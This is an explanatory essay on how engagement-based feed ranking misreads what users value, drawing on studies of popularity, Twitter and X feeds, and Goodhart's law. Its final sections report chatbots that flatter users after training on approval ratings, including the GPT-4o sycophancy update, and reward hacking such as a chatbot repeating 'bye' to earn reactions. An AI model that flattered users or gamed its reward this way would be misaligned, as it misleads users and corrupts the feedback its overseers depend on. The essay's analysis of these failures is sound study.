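Popularity counts may also change what people make. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, by Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 1,008 participants took turns to choose a small black-and-white image, alter it and add the result to the collection. In half of the 128 collections, they could see how often others had chosen each image. People who saw the counts made smaller changes and were less likely to turn an image into something new. For roughly the first four-fifths of the experiment, outside raters also found the images in these collections less beautiful and less creative. This gap narrowed towards the end and may have reversed, though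 the evidence for that is weak. If the early pattern holds more widely, better counting won't fully solve the problem, because a ranking can only select from the work people have made.

### Forged popularity

People have long faked popularity, for instance by paying theatregoers to applaud. Cumulative advantage makes early fakes especially effective. If someone adds nine fake downloads to song A at the start of the two-song model, A begins with ten downloads to B's one. Its expected final share rises from 50% to 91%, and it ends up ahead 99.9% of the time. If each song already had 500 downloads, the same nine fakes would raise A's expected share by less than half a percentage point.

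Music streaming shows how common forgery has become. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), an October announcement by the streaming service Deezer, reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters typically use bots to play the tracks so they can collect royalties. *The flood of AI music*, published by The Decoder, describes a man in North Carolina who pleaded guilty to collecting more than $8 million with hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and automated plays.

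Deezer sells its detection software, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem, and it can count only the fraud it detects. It withholds royalties for fraudulent streams and keeps all fully AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations. But AI music is probably not the main source of fraudulent streams. Deezer (2026) estimated that 8% of all its streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Even if AI tracks made up 3% of streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, they would account for about 2.6 percentage points of that 8%. At least two-thirds of the fraudulent streams therefore went to other music, and a recommender that filters out only AI tracks could still count those streams as popularity.

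## What people's behaviour shows about what they value

Even if a platform removed every bot, and every like and reply came from a real person who wasn't copying anybody, it would still have to work out what these people value from what they did. This is harder than supporters of ranking by engagement suggest when they argue that a user who keeps watching presumably wants to. Most people have stayed on an app longer than they meant to, and people often reply to a post because they think it is wrong.

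### Two selves sharing one feed

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who finds that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away. The host can't tell which from the empty bowl, and so can't know whether refilling it would be kind or unkind.

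In their model of this problem, the platform aims only to make its users better off, with no advertising or profit involved, but it can observe only what they do. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. With probability p, an item grips the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The reflective self can end the session only after an item that didn't grip the impulsive self. It also decides whether to open the app, and it correctly predicts how good a visit will be on average.

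After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants another. Until it has had enough, each item is worth v on average, and after that further items are worth nothing. Every item also takes up time that would have been worth W elsewhere. This gives two formulas:

expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items she wanted, and the second covers those she watched only because she couldn't stop. If the net benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app. The invented feeds below both have v = 2 and W = 1.

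| Feed (invented) | q | p | Items she wants | Further items she watches | Total viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science videos | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Celebrity clips | 0.83 | 0.80 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

A platform that measures viewing would rate the two feeds equally, although one does her five times as much good. If it then raises p to 0.85 by making the celebrity clips more gripping, she watches nearly 12 items, which the platform would count as a success, but her net benefit falls to about 0.3. At 0.86 the benefit turns negative and she quits, which would puzzle a team that had seen her viewing time rise with every earlier change. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the feed with the most viewing always leaves the user with no net benefit.

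Gripping content can still be good for users. In another of their examples, items that are harder to put down are also more valuable, so viewing and benefit rise together at first, then diverge. Engagement can also be a misleading measure when nobody is acting on impulse. If a video course of ten items, each worth 2, is padded out to twenty items worth 1.4 each, viewing doubles but the net benefit falls from 10 to 8. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement is close to the best policy for users if no item is very gripping and all items are worth about the same. A platform can't tell from viewing time alone whether its items meet those conditions.

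The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count. Someone who thinks an evening of celebrity clips is a fine way to relax could object that the "impulsive" self is simply enjoying itself.

### What else a platform could measure

In this model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so the number of visits is better evidence of benefit than their length. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the content has probably become more gripping rather than more useful. This supports the earlier argument for retention over clicks, but only if people open the app deliberately, since Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit out of the model.

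A platform could also ask users how much they want to watch and compare the answer with how much they actually watch. A fan of the celebrity clips would say six items and watch ten. The platform shouldn't make closing this gap its only goal, though, because a person who never visits also has no unwanted viewing.

Another option is to ask people after each session whether it was time well spent, and check whether people rate long sessions lower. In the model, once sessions pass a certain length, benefit falls with further length if p is greater than q, and rises if q is greater than p. A feed can pass this test and still waste a lot of time. For the celebrity clips, the average benefit rises from 1 for a one-item session to about 3.7 for a twenty-item session, even though four in ten views are unwanted. This is because she did want more in many of the long sessions.

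How people respond to interruptions may reveal more about what they value. A prompt suggesting a break gives them a chance to reflect on whether to continue. If many people leave as soon as they see one, they had probably already had enough. Autoplay can also be informative. If it raises viewing of celebrity gossip far more than of science videos, the gossip is probably more gripping. Kleinberg and colleagues caution that these inferences depend on the designer being right about how prompts and autoplay affect people.

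### Training a feed by holding back

Users can also try to fix the problem themselves by refusing to click on things they don't want more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worth the effort. In this model, the reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self decides for how long. The algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will hold people longest. In one of Shirali's examples, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. If she plays the singer's songs whenever the app suggests them, the app will keep suggesting them.

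Refusing has a price, because she enjoys the singer too, just not as much as she would enjoy having calm music while she works. Suppose the calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8. She gives up 8 each time she refuses, in return for a better feed later. When most other users favour the singer, so that the algorithm needs a lot of persuading, Shirali finds that refusing pays only if she looks ahead by more than

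value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

interactions. Here that is 10/(10 − 8) = 5. If the singer were worth 9, it would be 10. So the closer the tempting item is to what she wants, the more patient she has to be. Users who aren't patient enough give in, and the algorithm continues as before.

A small, slightly annoying button for showing disinterest makes this easier, because she can send the message without giving up the music. If the singer keeps her listening twice as long as the calm music does, and the annoyance of pressing the button counts as 1, the required horizon falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. The annoyance is useful because people who like the singer have no reason to put up with it.

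Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm understands their strategies perfectly. Real users know much less, so steering a real feed is probably harder. The result also weakens the argument that people who disliked their feeds would click on something else. A user may know what she wants and still click on the tempting item, because refusing it once would change her feed very little.

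### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Neither model shows how large the gap is in practice. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

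The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations of the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
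| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Most of these outcomes are based on the readers' own judgments, but labels from the language model GPT-4 gave similar results for the content of the tweets.

The last two rows matter most here. Over all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so predicted engagement was of some use as a guide to what they wanted. For political tweets, however, they preferred the most recent posts from the accounts they followed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it, so for political tweets, people's stated preference was for the kind of feed on which they spent less time. As in the other comparisons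 with chronological feeds, something in Twitter's ranking other than predicted engagement may have contributed.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each reader. They gave every tweet a score of 1 if the reader wanted to see more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest of the roughly twenty they had collected, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

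So people did want less hostility, mainly when it was directed at them. They had only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few civil posts from opponents to prefer. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell sharply without any increase in tweets from the reader's own side. People seem to have been indifferent to many of the hostile tweets, so a designer can remove those without overriding anybody's wishes.

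### Values and replies on X

Asking about individual tweets shows what people want to see, but not how that relates to what they care about in life. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared people's feeds with their basic values. In September and October 2024, 715 American X users, matched to the population by ethnicity, gender and party, installed a browser extension that collected their feeds. They also answered questions about 19 values, such as caring, tradition and personal security, from a standard psychological theory. A language model trained on human annotations labelled the values each post expressed.

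The researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed. They then ranked the 19 values by how much the feed promoted them and compared this ranking with how important the values were to each user. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and −1 would mean one was the reverse of the other.

The posts available from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302. The algorithm's selection from those posts was slightly negatively correlated with their values, at −0.150. It favoured posts expressing security, tradition and conformity to rules over those expressing care for others. The next table splits the results by party.

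| Users' own values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values the algorithm promoted, replication | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Values in posts they liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

The replication confirmed the gap between the parties but not the negative result for Republicans. The safest conclusion is that the algorithm matched Democrats' values poorly and had little relation, positive or negative, to Republicans' values.

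Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People mostly like and repost things that fit their values, but they also reply to things that don't. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement recorded, but in the weights Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted far more than a predicted like. A user who argues with a post might therefore see more posts like it and argue with those too. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news item about the study, reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table shows the opposite for likes and reposts, which account for most of the engagement.

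The evidence for the explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the mismatch. The engagement data consist of 961 events from 149 people, which would include only about 65 replies. The study is also observational, so nobody changed the weight on replies to see whether the feeds improved, and the researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. The estimates of what the algorithm promoted also appear to be averages across users. If so, they show that what X generally promoted suited people badly, but not that the algorithm based its choices on each person's own arguments. Epstein told 404 Media that X may simply carry more right-wing content, or that Democrats may be more willing to argue.

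This study prompted Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, to say that X had since changed its reply predictor. He added that X knew angry replies were bringing people more of the same, which partly supports the explanation. Because of the change, the correlations describe the algorithm of late 2024, and it would take a new study to show whether the mismatch has gone.

Replying to a post one dislikes, unlike eating too many chips, need not be a lapse of self-control. A person who corrects a false claim about vaccines may have thought carefully first and be glad she replied, without wanting a feed full of false claims. Young people interviewed for *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* described platforms treating engagement as interest even when it came from concern, disagreement or an attempt to support somebody else. A platform can misread even a perfectly self-controlled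 user's reply because the data don't include her reason for it. Prompts to take a break wouldn't fix this, but asking her whether she wants more such posts might.

### Whether people's answers are better evidence

People give up very little when they answer a survey, which is one reason to prefer behaviour as evidence. They may also describe the person they would like to be, or guess what the researcher hopes to hear. *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* reports a nationally representative survey of 511 Americans, who said that outrage and negativity spread widely on social media but shouldn't. People can easily say this and still choose to read about scandals.

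*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared how Americans aged 18 to 24 engaged with posts and what they said they wanted to see. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same types, according to how much of each they wanted in an ideal feed. Because they had only ten coins, they couldn't simply approve of everything. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, as rated mainly by NewsGuard, but did not engage with those sources significantly more.

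This result is weaker than it looks. The researchers counted a person as having a gap if she engaged with low-quality news after being told to react instinctively, but gave such news one coin or none. They excluded the four people who had no gap and based their results on 20 of those who did, so some difference between coins and clicks was guaranteed. Of the 38 people they could check, 34 had a gap, which suggests that it is common. But a single reaction was enough to count, and the posts people scrolled through were not the ones they spent coins on, so someone might just have found one post interesting. The coins also made people choose between posts, but not between reading the news and doing something more fun.

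In the second part of the study, the 20 participants each arranged a feed for a fictional person, who was a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Arranging a feed for someone else was meant to make them less worried about looking good. Their feeds favoured trustworthy sources and resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than random feeds did. They also mixed political viewpoints about as much as the engagement ranking, whereas in the study by Milli and colleagues, stated preferences led to fewer posts from political opponents. One possible reason is that people think others should see a range of views but are less keen to see one themselves. If so, the feeds people arrange for someone else show what they think others should see more than what they want to see themselves.

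The tweet-by-tweet answers that Milli and colleagues collected are harder to dismiss as reflecting only how people like to see themselves. People who wanted to seem fair-minded would presumably have rejected attacks on their opponents as well as attacks on their own side, yet their answers left attacks on opponents about as common as before. They may not have found this embarrassing, but the pattern looks more like an honest report of what they enjoy than an attempt to seem tolerant. That makes their rejection of the algorithm's political tweets more believable too.

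Neither people's behaviour nor their survey answers can reveal everything they want. *The Missing Link*, which proposes new institutions to improve online reading, points out that users cannot express a preference for qualities they can't observe, such as whether somebody has checked the facts. A reader who cares about accuracy may click on an unchecked story because it looks like a checked one, and may tell a survey that she wants more like it for the same reason. She can say that she wants accurate news, but someone else has to find out which stories are accurate.

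It therefore seems unwise to treat either clicks or survey answers as the truth and the other as error. Clicks are good evidence of what catches a person's attention, and often of what she likes. Answers are better evidence when they concern particular posts in her own feed and when they are negative about something she spends a lot of time on. Several platforms already combine the two by predicting survey answers and adding the predictions to the ranking score.

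### When the feed changes the person

People's tastes change, and a feed can change them, but everything so far assumes that the user has settled preferences which the platform tries to discover. In an invented example, a woman rates two possible feeds out of ten in January, and would rate each again in December after a year of using it.

| Feed (invented) | Her rating in January | Her rating in December, after a year of it |
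|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 8 | 8 |
| Political argument | 3 | 9 |

The gardening feed is much better by her January ratings, but the political feed is slightly better by her December ratings. She is sincere and may have thought carefully both times, so a better survey would not settle which feed is better.

If a platform goes by the ratings a user gives later, it can improve its score by making her easier to please. This can happen without the platform intending it, because an algorithm that learns which recommendations lead to high ratings a year later will favour those that make people easier to please. Going by her earlier ratings avoids this problem, but it would also count against a feed that taught her to love opera. She might welcome some changes in advance, like learning to enjoy difficult music, and dread others, like becoming angrier. Asking her about the change itself is probably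 the best available test, although she would have to judge a life she hasn't tried, and the platform would have to predict how each feed was likely to change her.

Some experimental evidence suggests that feeds change people. In the 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, switching the algorithm on changed some political opinions, and switching it off did not reverse the change. These included views on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram switched the algorithm off and found no political effects. If a feed's influence lasts after the algorithm is switched off, those experiments could have missed it, because their participants had already been exposed. Political opinions differ from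 preferences about what to read, but people on X's algorithm also followed new accounts, which changes what they read.

This also complicates the studies of Twitter and X. Milli and colleagues used the chronological feed to represent people's own choices of whom to follow, but they note that the algorithm influences those choices over time by showing people new accounts. Comparing the chronological and algorithmic feeds on a single day can therefore miss part of the algorithm's effect. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* suggests that values may shift too, but it doesn't measure how much. Epstein and colleagues surveyed people who were already active on X, so the algorithm may have helped to form some of the values they judged it against.

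## What happens when an imperfect measure is optimised

Clicks, return visits and survey answers are all evidence of what is good for a platform's users, but all of them are sometimes misleading. Even a measure that is right on average can cause a ranking algorithm to choose the wrong posts. This is because the algorithm chooses the posts with the highest scores, rather than a random selection, and very high scores are often partly due to error.

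The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in monetary policy in 1975. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law in a later version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: once people make a measure their goal, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that are all called Goodhart's law.

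| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example in a feed (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing scores that are too high | A dull post comes first because the model overestimated its appeal |
| Extremal | The proxy and the target are related differently at extreme values | Twenty minutes of viewing suggests a good video, but six hours suggests a problem |
| Causal | An action raises the proxy without affecting the target | A bigger like button brings more likes for the same posts |
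| Adversarial | Other people exploit the proxy for their own ends | A publisher writes headlines to start arguments |

### Selecting for error

The simplest model treats the proxy as the target plus an error:

proxy = target + error

Suppose the target and the error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero. The best estimate of the target is then the proxy multiplied by Cov(target, proxy)/Var(proxy). Var is the variance, which measures how spread out a quantity is, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. Because the error is unrelated to the target, the covariance is just Var(target), and the variance of the proxy is Var(target) + Var(error). This gives

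E[target | proxy = m] = m × Var(target) / (Var(target) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so an item that scores 4 on the proxy has an expected target of 2 and an expected error of 2. An item that scores 3 has an expected target of only 1.5. As Scott Garrabrant points out in the earlier essay *Goodhart Taxonomy*, if this error is the only problem, a designer should still pick the item with the highest score, but expect it to be less good than it looks.

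The result of optimising an imperfect measure depends on how its errors are distributed. Under a normal distribution, huge errors almost never happen. Other distributions have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are rare but not negligible. The errors in popularity counts may well be heavy-tailed, because early luck compounds.

In an invented example, the quality of a million posts follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one version, every score has a normally distributed error with the same standard deviation as quality. In the other, one post in every thousand has an error between 10 and 1,000, perhaps because a quarrel broke out in the comments, and the rest have no error.

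| Posts selected | Average quality with normal errors | Average quality with rare, huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 2.43 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | About 0 |
| Top 0.01% | 2.80 | About 0 |

The measure with rare errors is better for choosing the top 10% or the top 1%. But the thousand posts with quarrels fill the top 0.1%, and their average quality is no higher than that of randomly chosen posts.

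Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If errors are independent of the target and have sufficiently thin tails, harder selection keeps raising the expected target, without limit if the target has no upper limit. If the errors have heavy tails and the target's tails are thinner, the expected target eventually falls back to the average for unselected items. They also examined two reward models (programs that score a chatbot's answers) and found that the scores looked thin-tailed, which is encouraging for chatbots but provides little evidence about feeds.

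Thin-tailed errors are also not enough if the errors depend on the target. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the proxy is perfectly accurate for very good and very bad items and has errors only for middling ones. The errors are thin-tailed and average zero, yet middling items get all the highest scores.

### What the measure leaves out

A ranking score can also omit something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that such an omission can be ruinous even when the system measures everything else perfectly. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. The attributes share a limited budget, so past some point more of one means less of another. The score includes only some of these attributes, and the system raises the score as far as it can.

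If such a system settles, every attribute omitted from the score ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the system could raise the score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one that is in the score, so it would not yet have settled.

People may still be better off overall at that point, so the main theorem needs two more conditions. First, roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, as can happen when each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall a long way. Optimising any fixed, incomplete score then eventually leaves people worse off than at the start, and there is no limit to how much worse off if the omitted attribute can fall without limit.

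Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Overall benefit is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. In the table, the starting point is invented, no attribute can fall below zero, and the score includes only revenue and engagement quality.

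| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Overall benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout. A team that watched only the score would have good reason to be pleased at the halfway point, but no warning that raising it further was doing harm.

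The model allows two remedies. One is to stop the system from changing the omitted attributes, so that every gain in the score is a real gain. This is hard for attributes that nobody has thought of or can measure. The other is to keep revising the score. Designers include the attributes where a small increase would currently do the most good for the resources it uses, let the system make a small change, and then choose again. In the example, they would stop when all four attributes reached 5. Revising the score works only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for people to react. Combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state in the model.

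How far the theorem applies to a real feed depends on whether the attributes compete. Revenue and diversity probably do, because a feed has a limited number of places. Accuracy may compete less, since an accurate story can replace an inaccurate one and sometimes be just as interesting.

### How creators respond

Both of these models assume the designer faces a fixed world, but people who post for a living watch what succeeds and change what they make. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary in a Harvard journal, argues that when ranking rewards some messages, posters learn which ones spread, so the posts available for anyone to see gradually change.

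A publisher that tries ten styles of headline each month and keeps the two that reach the most people will drift towards whatever the ranking score rewards, including the score's mistakes, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anybody. Provoking a quarrel is usually cheaper than reporting a story well, so the part of the score that comes from error may grow faster than the part that reflects what the score is meant to measure.

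Clementson's argument, which presents no new data, suggests another reason why the Facebook and Instagram experiments found no political effects. Both groups in such an experiment see posts from the same publishers, who have already adapted to the ranking that everyone else gets, so the experiment can't detect the effect of that adaptation.

Tests on old data can similarly miss harm, because the data don't change in response to the algorithm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulate a recommender whose suggestions alter its user's preferences, and find that optimising the measure can do active harm, which a test on a fixed dataset would miss.

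### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family. He said research had found this better for well-being than passively watching videos or reading articles, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Drawing on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz report a less public motive in their Wall Street Journal investigation, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

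To measure how "meaningful" an interaction was, the company's internal system gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. It then applied multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. A friend's long comment on a post about a dog's death is probably meaningful, but a long comment calling a stranger an idiot can also earn a lot of points.

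Some of the results were good. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests that August. Users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful, and these posts were also more trustworthy. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. Data scientists at the company found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the new formula favoured.

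Publishers and political parties adapted. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He cited a post about things white people say that drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals did poorly. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

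This is good evidence that producers believed the ranking rewarded anger and acted on that belief, but weaker evidence of how much angrier Facebook became as a result. BuzzFeed had a reason to complain because its traffic had fallen by 13%, and a party that has become more negative may prefer to blame an algorithm. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio) also finds that boosting likes or reshares can amplify misinformation, because the ranking and users' behaviour influence each other. Some of the change could therefore have come from the ranking itself rather than from what parties wrote.

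Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, noting that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent, and that the company had a team to find and reduce such problems.

That team found a partial fix. One term in the formula raised the ranking of posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this term for civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it if there was a "material tradeoff" with the measure of meaningful interactions. Facebook had adopted that measure as a sign of well-being, and was now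 using it to decide whether to extend an improvement. Nearly a year and a half later, the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive topics the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Companies train chatbots in a similar way to the algorithms that rank posts. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days later.

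OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said that it will block a launch over problems like this even when the test results look good.

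Later research suggests that human raters' bias towards agreeable answers is fairly small. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between chatbot answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often, but only by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Agreement was often appropriate because the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in the dataset of votes by chatbot users, but slightly negative in the dataset that sampled people across five countries to study their values. The bias therefore depends very much on who does the rating and how.

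Training can amplify a small bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of training that multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training optimises, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and agreeing earns one point more than correcting the user. After training, it will agree 40% of the time at β = 1 and 83% of the time at β = 3, although the ratings behind the reward haven't changed. The paper also derives the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents this increase. Applying the penalty requires a way to detect when the model endorses a false belief, and the model would still agree 20% of the time, as it did before training.

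Other developers have found more specific faults in approval data. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, and seldom reward a useful clarifying question. The developers stopped training directly on predicted approval and kept it as one of several scores for choosing between answers. Flattery also has causes other than ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models.

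In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This may not be enough if the company judges satisfaction by whether people come back. A 2026 study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng of Stanford, found that 11 leading systems affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. In experiments with 2,405 participants, flattering answers left people less willing to repair a quarrel. Yet participants rated those answers higher in quality and were more likely to use the system again, according to *Why AI that says ‘you’re right’ could be dangerous* in The Indian Express. These findings weaken the case for treating return visits as a sign of benefit, although the effects followed brief use and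 don't show that flattered users stay for years.

### When a rough proxy is good enough

Optimising a proxy can produce good results. In the example with a million posts, both measures were very useful for finding the top 1%. The outcome depends on how selective the system is and what kind of errors it makes.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit for heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation between proxy and target is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of items than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. That limit is about the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. X chooses from well over a thousand candidate posts, so the first fifteen or so in a feed are roughly the top 1%, and it is hard to imagine an engagement measure that tracks what is good that closely. The limit is much looser when errors are normally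 distributed. By their formula for that case, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 remains useful until the system is selecting about one item in 50 billion.

A rough proxy is probably good enough when huge errors are rare, the system isn't very selective, the qualities the proxy omits can't decline much, and creators have little to gain from gaming it. A local library's reading list might meet these conditions, but a political feed with hundreds of millions of users probably doesn't.

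Designers can also optimise less. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised a chatbot's answers for a smaller model's score, the large model's score rose and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one the smaller model scored highest, the gain in the large model's score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d measures how far the chosen answers had moved from the chatbot's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Stopping early can therefore preserve most of the benefit, but Gao and colleagues could locate the peak only because they had the large model's score. To know when to stop, a platform needs a measure of its target other than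 the one it is optimising.

Giving an imperfect signal less weight can reduce the distortion caused by optimising it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "Love" reactions, which users often gave to messages ending in an affectionate goodbye. When this reward had a high weight, the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and some answers repeated the word over and over. With a moderate weight, the share rose to 2.0%, without the repetition.

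Using several measures helps if their errors are independent. If each measure's error has the same variance as the target, an item with an average score of 4 has an expected target of 2 with one measure, 2.7 with two and 3.2 with four. But engagement signals often share their errors. *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* describes how the discussion forum LessWrong tried a commercial recommender that raised clicks by 20–30%, mostly by showing people clickbait. Votes didn't correct this, because people voted for the clickbait at least as much. Reserving half the recommendations for posts more than a year old reduced clicks, but the developer judged the recommendations better, partly by reading through them. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) suggests that predicting several behaviours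 over several periods, instead of one immediate reaction, also makes it easier to see when a model is gaming its reward.

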